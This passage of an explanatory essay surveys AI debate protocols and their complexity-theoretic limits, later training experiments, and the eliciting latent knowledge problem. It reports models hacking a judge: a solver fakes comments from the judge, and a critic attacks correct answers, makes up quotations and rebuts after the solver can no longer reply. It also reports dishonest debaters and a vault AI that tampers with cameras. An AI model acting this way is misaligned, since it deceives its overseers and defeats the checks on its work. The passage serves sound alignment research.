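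The dishonest debater can now split each of these claims in two. To defend A, they pick another such statement, B, and claim both "if B, then A" and "if that first claim is true, then A". Both claims are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one is true, and B determines which. They split "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement, C. The table shows which claim contains the error.

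| A | Statement that decides it | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| True | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| True | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Each case has a probability of one in four. Splitting a true claim this way produces two true claims, and splitting a false one produces one of each, so if the original claim is false, every level contains exactly one false claim. After ten levels there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, claims. An honest debater who has to guess which claim to follow at each level will find the false one about once in 1,024 debates.

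For physics, the recipe is less exact. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, is about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, and sounds like something an honest person would say. They assert the subclaim and that it supports the answer, then repeat. In the end they are either defending something true or relying on many plausible falsehoods that nobody has challenged. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were using. They published examples about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no easier way to find the flaws than to check every step.

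### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge who refused to trust any long argument that a single mistake would ruin would often reject honest arguments too. An expert may solve a problem quickly using concepts and shortcuts that took years to learn, but a layperson can't check those, so the expert has to replace them with many small steps. One of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step in that argument to favour the honest side. If the judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 independent steps, there is still about a one in four chance of at least one error.

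Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say that the chance of an error is small enough to trust the conclusion, and the other say that there must be an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. The judge could tell them apart by checking enough steps, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

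The honest debater could instead argue that the opponent's reasoning is suspicious. A physicist may well sense that a problem about forces would be simpler in terms of energy, and that someone who avoids energy is trying to mislead. But the physicist is relying on a rule of thumb learned from experience, and a lay judge can't check it. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something fishy in a debate about mechanics, but in one about quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable line of argument looked like.

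### What remains of the theorem

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the guarantee shrinks to a class of problems called MA, for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin writes a proof, and Arthur, who has polynomial time and can toss coins, checks it. Under the standard definition, given by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, if the answer is "yes", some proof convinces Arthur with probability above two thirds, and if it is "no", every proof convinces him with probability below one third. The table compares this with the earlier results.

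| What the judge relies on | Debaters' computing power | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | No debaters | P |
| One model's written proof | Unlimited | NP |
| A debate | Unlimited | PSPACE |
| A debate with cross-examination | Unlimited | NEXP |
| A debate | Polynomial time | MA |

MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE, and many theorists suspect that it equals NP. The proof has to be short enough for Merlin to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano observed that anyone able to check that many steps doesn't need an elaborate game. Both debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can check them. This would still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to check. But debate was originally attractive because checking one branch could be enough to judge an argument tree far too large for anyone to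 write down.

The loss affected other proposals too, because researchers had begun to compare them by the complexity classes they reached. Hubinger (2020) had proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that some versions of amplification reach even larger classes than debate does. Those proofs also assume optimal models, and one commenter replied that no physical machine could play that well. If so, the proofs show what the training would reward but not what a real model would learn to do.

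Barnes and Christiano wrote that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". They had never expected debaters with unlimited computing power, but had hoped that a model's own way of representing a problem would let it find the flaw in a huge argument, even if it could never have written the whole argument down. An obfuscated argument defeats this because the dishonest debater chooses its structure, and can choose one that the model's concepts don't fit. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but they came to think that real debaters would resemble the ones in it less closely than they had hoped.

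Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least a tenth of the steps, checking 44 steps at random will find an error 99 percent of the time. The same 44 checks would find the single false claim among 1,024 only about 4 percent of the time. But they believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments this robust, or by ones small enough to check. Later protocols depend on finding questions that can be answered with such arguments.

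### How much the human study showed

The team published very little data. They did not report how many debates they held or how often each side won, so readers can't tell how close the judges came to the 90 percent target. The call for dishonest volunteers has no published results. The team improved the judging by choosing people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, but they did not report how accurate those judges were.

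Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for having people pretend to be models and seeing what happened. She and her colleagues had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could become good at producing them. She did not think this should necessarily convince other people. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments.

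The logical construction doesn't depend on any of this. It shows that a dishonest strategy exists wherever a debater can find enough statements that neither side can settle, and that counts against the proposal under a worst-case standard. The study provides almost no evidence about how often debate would mislead a judge on ordinary questions. Even so, by April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate and thought it was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

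## Debate since 2020: narrower theorems, better protocols and a new fault in training

The error in an obfuscated argument is hidden in a branching tree of claims too large for anyone to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the earliest repair, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. It removes the branches by having one debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater disputes a step, and a person judges only that step.

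With this method, an honest debater needs little more computation to win than it needed to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets. Developers could train a model to draft contracts this way while human raters read only a few sentences of each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to people who judge inconsistently, and had a computer check the extension's main theorem in the proof language Lean.

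Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out its whole argument. For a large change to a program, it would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The method therefore lets people check an argument with little effort if it is short enough to write out, but it doesn't extend to the huge arguments that made debate attractive in 2018.

### An opponent who only has to doubt

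Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, brings back the branches and gives the opponent an easier job. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out the corrected version. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true, and never has to find the faulty step.

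Each round starts with a claim and the probability Bob has given it, and then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it makes the original claim true.
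4. Alice gains or loses points, then picks the subclaim for the next round.

Her reward for a round is:

ρ^(−k) × s × (v − p)

Here k is the number of rounds still to come, and p is the probability Bob gave the claim earlier. The value of v is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. The value of s is 1 if Alice said Bob was too low, −1 if she said he was too high, and 0 if she said he was about right. Bob receives the opposite of her reward. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. (Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first estimate.)

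Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for the subclaims make it true only half the time. If Alice said he was too high, she earns 0.4 points on average, before scaling by ρ. If she said he was too low, she loses 0.4. So she gains points on average only by finding a real inconsistency and correctly saying whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

This removes the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to guess which one was false. Now he can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His answer implies that the main claim is false, while giving each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times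 out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero.

### Why true arguments have to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob denies the claim and says that exactly one of the subclaims is false, giving each a 99 percent probability of being true. Alice knows he is wrong, but on any one subclaim he is off by only one percentage point. If he does this again one level further down, he is off by only one in ten thousand, and Alice earns almost nothing, just as she would if she were lying.

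He can't do this if the argument is stable, meaning that small chances of error in its subclaims leave only a small chance that its conclusion is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be flawed, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Bob therefore can't deny the majority without giving some favourable study at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and Alice can exploit an error that large. Here ρ is 4, while for the chain of 100 necessary steps it is 100.

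The reward scaling makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before. If Bob lies for several rounds, he must eventually either tell the truth or face the human judgement, and an honest Alice then wins more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. Bob can spread his doubt over any false argument, stable or not, so on average Alice can't profit from lying. A true answer wins if Alice can find even one stable argument for it. If she can't, the protocol rejects it, because it can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematics and leaving the less exact claims to debate.

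Barnes admired the technical work, but wrote that it shouldn't change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. In her view, the difficult part had always been telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same. A judge can stop liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that rejects the honest ones too, and so does prover-estimator debate. The long honest physics argument she had published with Christiano, for example, would probably count as unstable.

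The protocol's designers had conceded much of this when they announced it. They credited Barnes with discussing the need for stability, and said they did not yet know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. One reply to her pointed out that many researchers had expected obfuscation to let liars win, and that those researchers had reason to change their minds. The theorem shows that debate can fail safely, but not that it would have worked on the physics questions that exposed the problem.

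The 2025 version's general recipe for a stable argument was to collect many independent pieces of evidence, but the judge cannot confirm that they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post by someone outside the field, argues that a dishonest prover could exploit this. For example, ten studies that all use the same faulty data would look like ten independent pieces of evidence. No specialist had checked the post's argument when it appeared, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues had listed the same gap as an open problem.

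### What the theorem requires

The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one subclaim is given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors.

The corrected theorem still rests on strong assumptions, and it guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up, and Bob must be able to draw on anything Alice can compute. Bob's work also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

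The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, and finding those answers would take an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar Bob.

### How sensitive an argument may be

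*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol that removes some of these limits. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or he can pick a subclaim and continue the debate there. A person judges the final subclaim.

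In their example, an AI system doing social science defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If there is really no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks at random from the papers she counted as support, his chance of finding a misreported one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4.

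Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. One misreported paper would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that combines many imprecise judgements and would fail if one of them changed.

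The idea extends to any way of combining subclaims through a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the sensitivity, ρ. If he uses the weights that reach this minimum and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on an error. The sensitivity is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the 50 papers out of 99, and 99 for a proof with 99 necessary steps.

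This ρ is equivalent to the one in prover-estimator debate, so the new protocol covers the same class of questions. Its guarantee is stronger, because honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make that strategy harder to train.

The chance of catching the error shrinks with each level. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a single debate has at least a 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie. About 4,700 debates would be enough to catch it with 99 percent probability. That is still far less work than checking the whole tree, which has about 9.5 billion endpoints if every claim splits into 99. But if the sensitivity is 10, that minimum chance per debate falls to 1 in 100,000.

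Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the usual model of human judgement. This model treats a person as a black box, so a protocol can get yes-or-no answers but can't examine how the person reached them. Suppose an honest Bob helps the judge, and the two of them can see the whole tree but can ask only a limited number of questions. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is another possible set of human answers that reverses the conclusion and differs from the real one only where they are unlikely to look. They can't tell which set is real without asking on the order of ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels. In the five-level example, they would need about 820 questions to be right 90 percent of the time.

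Before this result, stability might have been a weakness of one protocol that a better one could avoid. Now theorists can go further only by changing the model. The strongest known results on interactive proofs open the black box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for people, which would mean reading the code that produces their judgements. They do not rule out a milder change to the model, or a protocol in which Bob exploits the limits on Alice's computing power.

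*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without an opponent but needs similar conditions. Either the argument must survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, which is a form of stability, or the answers must have a special algebraic structure.

### Debate as a training signal

The theorems describe what good play would achieve, not whether a model will learn to play well. In most experiments up to 2024, existing models argued before a judge without being trained to debate. Debate helped when only the debaters could read the relevant text, and otherwise gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters on reading questions, with the text hidden from the judge, raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

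The most informative test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller model as the judge. The judge never saw the true answers and didn't change during training. In the ordinary version, the model proposed a solution and the judge's approval was its reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

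| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, though the absolute gain was only two points.

The difference after the peak mattered more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the solver had learned judge hacking, or winning a judge's approval by means other than being right. It began adding comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, these appeared in about 90 percent of its answers, and by 60 percent, in nearly all. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic present, accuracy stayed near its peak. On the tasks debate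 is meant for, developers won't have true answers to tell them when to stop training, so a method that holds its gains is a good deal more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

### The cap on the critic

These results depended on limiting what the critic could show the judge. The critic could reason privately at any length, but its visible argument had to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In early runs without a limit, its arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

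Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and told the judge that flaws were catastrophic. One version of its instructions said to confirm correct solutions, but it attacked them anyway because it was rewarded for attacking. The limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, which is the main reason to have a critic.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing and often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level debate had reached with the normal judge, even though the replies, like the critic's arguments, were full of capital letters and accusations. This is tentative evidence that extra turns can compensate for a weak judge, although the quality of the debates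 was poor.

Another of their experiments bears on the claim from 2018 that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when they trained it with the true answers, but improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Being able to recognise the right answer was evidently not enough to convince this judge. They suspect that the judge was too rarely swayed, or its votes too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

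A smaller experiment by Wells and colleagues, described in July 2026, showed the same fault in a plainer form. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, and its final accuracy fell between the results for the judge alone and for the true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it once the solver could no longer reply. This also happened with a stronger judge, but it developed more slowly.

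The solver could keep improving because even a judge that rejects most solutions may favour the better ones. However, each version was run only once, and Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think led the team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially.

### Whether the critic has to be an opponent

Researchers don't yet agree on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by generating many attempts and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each of 28 coding, puzzle and proof problems, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. On the coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval without a critic lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques brought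 no significant further gain. Letting the solver reply improved results on coding and puzzles but worsened them on proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where an untrained critic did no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver can learn tricks over a long training run that work against a fixed critic on every problem, and selecting among 50 attempts at one problem can't reveal such tricks. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method, along with the fact that its debaters answered without reasoning first.

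Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested a gentler format without training, in which the critic could agree with the solution, and compared it with letting the solver argue alone. Debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions. The judge's accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points on logic puzzles with two of Google's models, and by 7.6 points on coding with two Qwen models. Further replies added nothing, which is a poor sign for debate because it was supposed to work by following an argument down to its decisive point.

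Their analysis suggests why replies didn't matter. The format helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge seems largely to have adopted the critic's verdict. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2024 training study, objected that a critic who can agree is not really an opponent, so this looked more like a better grading procedure than a test of debate. A judge who defers to the critic is only as reliable as the critic, and debate was meant to work even when neither debater could be trusted.

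### Learning the winning strategy

Prover-estimator debate has had one full trial, and it failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and the estimator, on questions about long passages of text. Larger models made the final judgements. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at its equilibrium even though ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium, and argue that a larger model wouldn't solve this by itself.

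The trial is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts instead of using the protocol's own reward. But their general worry has theoretical support.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier theorems treat the judge's standards as known and ask only whether a winning strategy exists. If the debaters have to discover those standards from the verdicts, then on some problems opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Occasional errors by the judge can also do disproportionate harm, since for any constant d there are problems in which k wrong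 verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. These are constructed cases, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

Human judges may be harder to mislead than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on two-answer questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. People were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for an assigned answer. When AI models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

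The gain for people is encouraging because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. But guessing at random would have given 50 percent accuracy, and the physics team in 2019 had aimed for more than 90. When groups of people voted, with confident people's votes counting for more, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. The debaters weren't trained to persuade these judges either, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare against a critic like the one at Google DeepMind.

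### A narrower proposal that developers can now train

The failure that stopped work on debate in 2020 is now less serious. At least in theory, a dishonest debater can no longer win by making an argument too confusing for an equally capable opponent to refute. An honest debater whose only argument is delicate still loses, and the lower bound gives us less reason to expect a better protocol to change that. Judge hacking by the critic appeared when researchers trained the players, and any fix for it also restricts what an honest critic can say.

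Debate now rests on more assumptions than it did in 2018, but most of them are more believable. The original theorem required debaters with unlimited computing power, while the newer ones require stable arguments, debaters of similar ability, and a prover who knows the answers to its own subclaims. Each of these may hold for some questions but not others. The idealised judge remains from the original proposal, and the training runs cast more doubt on that assumption than on any other.

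The scope of debate has narrowed from any problem in PSPACE to questions with stable arguments, and its goal has also changed. The 2018 game was meant to reward honesty in both debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts, so they consider it normal for the critic to lie. This is a reasonable way to train for better answers, but it no longer gives people a debate they can read and trust.

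Researchers working on debate have not published probabilities of success, but they have sounded more optimistic since Barnes left. Kenton and colleagues call their results a positive update on whether debate is feasible. So far they have shown this only for mathematics, where they could check the answers. They propose trying it next on tasks with no answer key, where a persuasive critic would be harder to catch.

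## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem published together with its counterexamples

The 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is about the knowledge that amplification and debate can't elicit. It grew partly out of Christiano's work on imitative generalisation. Christiano and colleagues went through nine training methods and described, for each, a situation in which a model would have the right answer but give a wrong one, and they offered no solution.

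### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tries out many sequences on the predictor, estimates how people would rate each predicted video, and carries out the sequence with the highest estimated rating.

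A video of a diamond on its pedestal gets a good rating whether or not the diamond is there. Some action sequences that the owner can't follow may swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and a powerful search could settle on one of those. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that defeats all of them. Christiano and colleagues did not want owners to have to keep adding sensors to guard against the system that runs the vault.

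But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its calculations must reflect the tampering. The proposal is to add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations (the numbers it computes while making a prediction) and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

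People can't label thefts they can't detect, so the natural approach is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. In the easy cases, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering it attempts is blatant, and people label what happened. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that this would work, but two very different reporters would get every easy case right.

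The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's location and looks up which of those three categories it falls into.

The human simulator uses only the actions and the video. It calculates what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer, ignoring nearly everything the predictor has worked out.

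| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief hangs a crude picture over the camera and takes the diamond | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief sends the camera a perfect fake image and takes the diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

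The reporters differ only in the last row, and the training data cannot include a correctly labelled case of that kind, because the labellers would have called it safe. If a mislabelled one were included, the simulator would score better than the translator. A vault relying on the simulator to find plans with reassuring answers would again be searching for plans that fool people.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem in a chatbot. Someone asks whether it is now completely honest, and it says yes, because that is what the person is likely to believe. When the person asks for a superintelligent insight, it blames all their problems on people they already dislike.

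### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues did their research as a game. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a world in which the method produces a bad reporter, specifying how the predictor works inside and how people reason. The builder can argue that this world is implausible or contradictory, and if that fails, has to propose a new method. The breaker may choose an unlikely world, but the failure has to be blatant, meaning that the question concerns something concrete, the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and the model evidently had the right answer.

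In most of the counterexamples, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as where the diamond is and whether the camera works, with rules for how the probability of each depends on others. Someone who observes a few of the variables can use the rules to infer the rest. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues saw no reason why a method that works on them should fail on a Bayes net.

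They also left out borderline questions, such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone replaces it piece by piece. They thought plain answers to plain questions might be enough for safety, since people who can tell that they are alive and well can work out the harder questions later. But suppose a brilliant manipulator picks an advertisement that leads someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. No plain question about this has a false answer, so even a perfect reporter might not raise the alarm. They had a rough idea for handling such cases separately but said it needed much more work.

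### Better labels

One way to tell the reporters apart is to find cases where the labels are right but a person watching would be wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few others will see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

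The breaker answers with a more diligent simulator, which checks all one hundred. It matches the operator's labels in every case where the predictor had detected the trick, so the translator no longer has an advantage over it. The simulator still fails later, when the vault's AI uses an attack that isn't on anyone's list, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't understand.

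People could add to the list by learning more, with AI assistants to speed up the science. Christiano and colleagues generously assumed that the earlier proposals, debate or amplification, had already produced honest and capable assistants. Their counterexample is that ordinary training might still learn some things with much less compute than any process of explanation could. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the predictor, because developers might otherwise skip it. Within that limit, the best-informed people would still have gaps in their knowledge, and a simulator of them would have the same gaps.

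Imitative generalisation was supposed to close the gaps by having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the video very well and still not know how to tell from the model whether the diamond was safe, which was the original problem. Christiano and colleagues called this special case "ontology identification", and were unsure whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

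### Penalising complexity

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" could find no data that would always separate the reporters, so it turns to how each one works internally. Developers can penalize a reporter during training for some feature that the simulator has and the translator lacks. Complexity looks like a good candidate because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

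However, the dictionary can be the larger of the two. Christiano and colleagues worked through a case based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor has learned these rules and keeps track of every cell.

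The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have learned to think in terms of objects. One kind always has five live cells and drifts diagonally, and another has four and stays still. When two objects collide, they turn into a churning mess that occasionally produces a new object.

Now someone asks how likely a drifting object is to be at a certain place and time. The translator has a dictionary that gives the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. It adds up the probabilities that the predictor assigns to histories in which the right pattern appears at that place and time. The simulator reads the block counts from the predicted histories and applies people's own rules about drifting and colliding to work out what they would believe, so it doesn't need the patterns.

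Suppose that people's rules about objects take 10,000 bits to write down, and that there are five kinds of object, each an irregular pattern that takes one bit per cell to describe.

| Cells in each pattern | Translator's dictionary | Simulator's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 2,000 | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

A penalty on complexity favours the translator when the patterns are small, but favours the simulator by a factor of 500 when they are large. The simulator's rules might also grow with the patterns, but more slowly. The same happens with running time. The translator has to compare every cell in a pattern, while people observe larger objects more coarsely, so simulating their reasoning doesn't become much more work.

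### Other ways to tell the reporters apart

A penalty on computation time has one advantage over a penalty on complexity. The translator can reuse the extensive reasoning the predictor has already done about what is going on, while the simulator has to reason from the video all over again. That helps only if the training questions make the simulator's reasoning hard. Questions that are too hard for both reporters, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help to separate them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would be hard to answer by simulation and easy by translation, and they left this open for further research.

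"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen tears an hour later. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait for the end of the video, because what a person will believe depends on whether the screen tears.

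In the counterexample, a more careful thief first makes sure that the camera will always show a diamond, and steals the real one only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it has enough to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point gets a smaller penalty than one that waits until the predictor has computed whether the diamond is stolen.

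Another idea is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The translator gives nonsense if someone swaps in a different predictor, while the simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it finds a different one. This check requires a description of the predictor, which may be short even if the predictor is large, just as the Game of Life has the same few rules on a grid of any size.

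Consistency checks came closest to working. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over a range of plans, the vault stops the robber 1 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the time it tampers with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor has learned that this step can corrupt the camera, so it predicts a 49 percent chance of tampering for these plans. People notice the step but don't know that it matters.

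In these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond will consider tampering and a real rescue equally likely, since each normally happens 1 percent of the time. The simulator therefore attributes half of these videos to tampering and half to a real rescue.

| Reporter | Tampering | Real rescue | Both | Both, if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
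| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and rescue almost never happen together, although nothing in the vault prevents both. This is because the simulator infers causes backwards from the video, and either one alone is enough to explain it. Developers could look for such patterns and penalise them.

A dishonest reporter could in turn look for the patterns that would expose it and adjust its answers. To do this, it has to know where people are mistaken, but it may not need the whole predictor to find out. If the predictor's network of variables is a trillion times the size of people's, a model only twice the size of people's might reveal enough of their mistakes, and consulting it many times would still take far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far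 from watertight" and thought some check might well give the translator a large advantage.

### The prize

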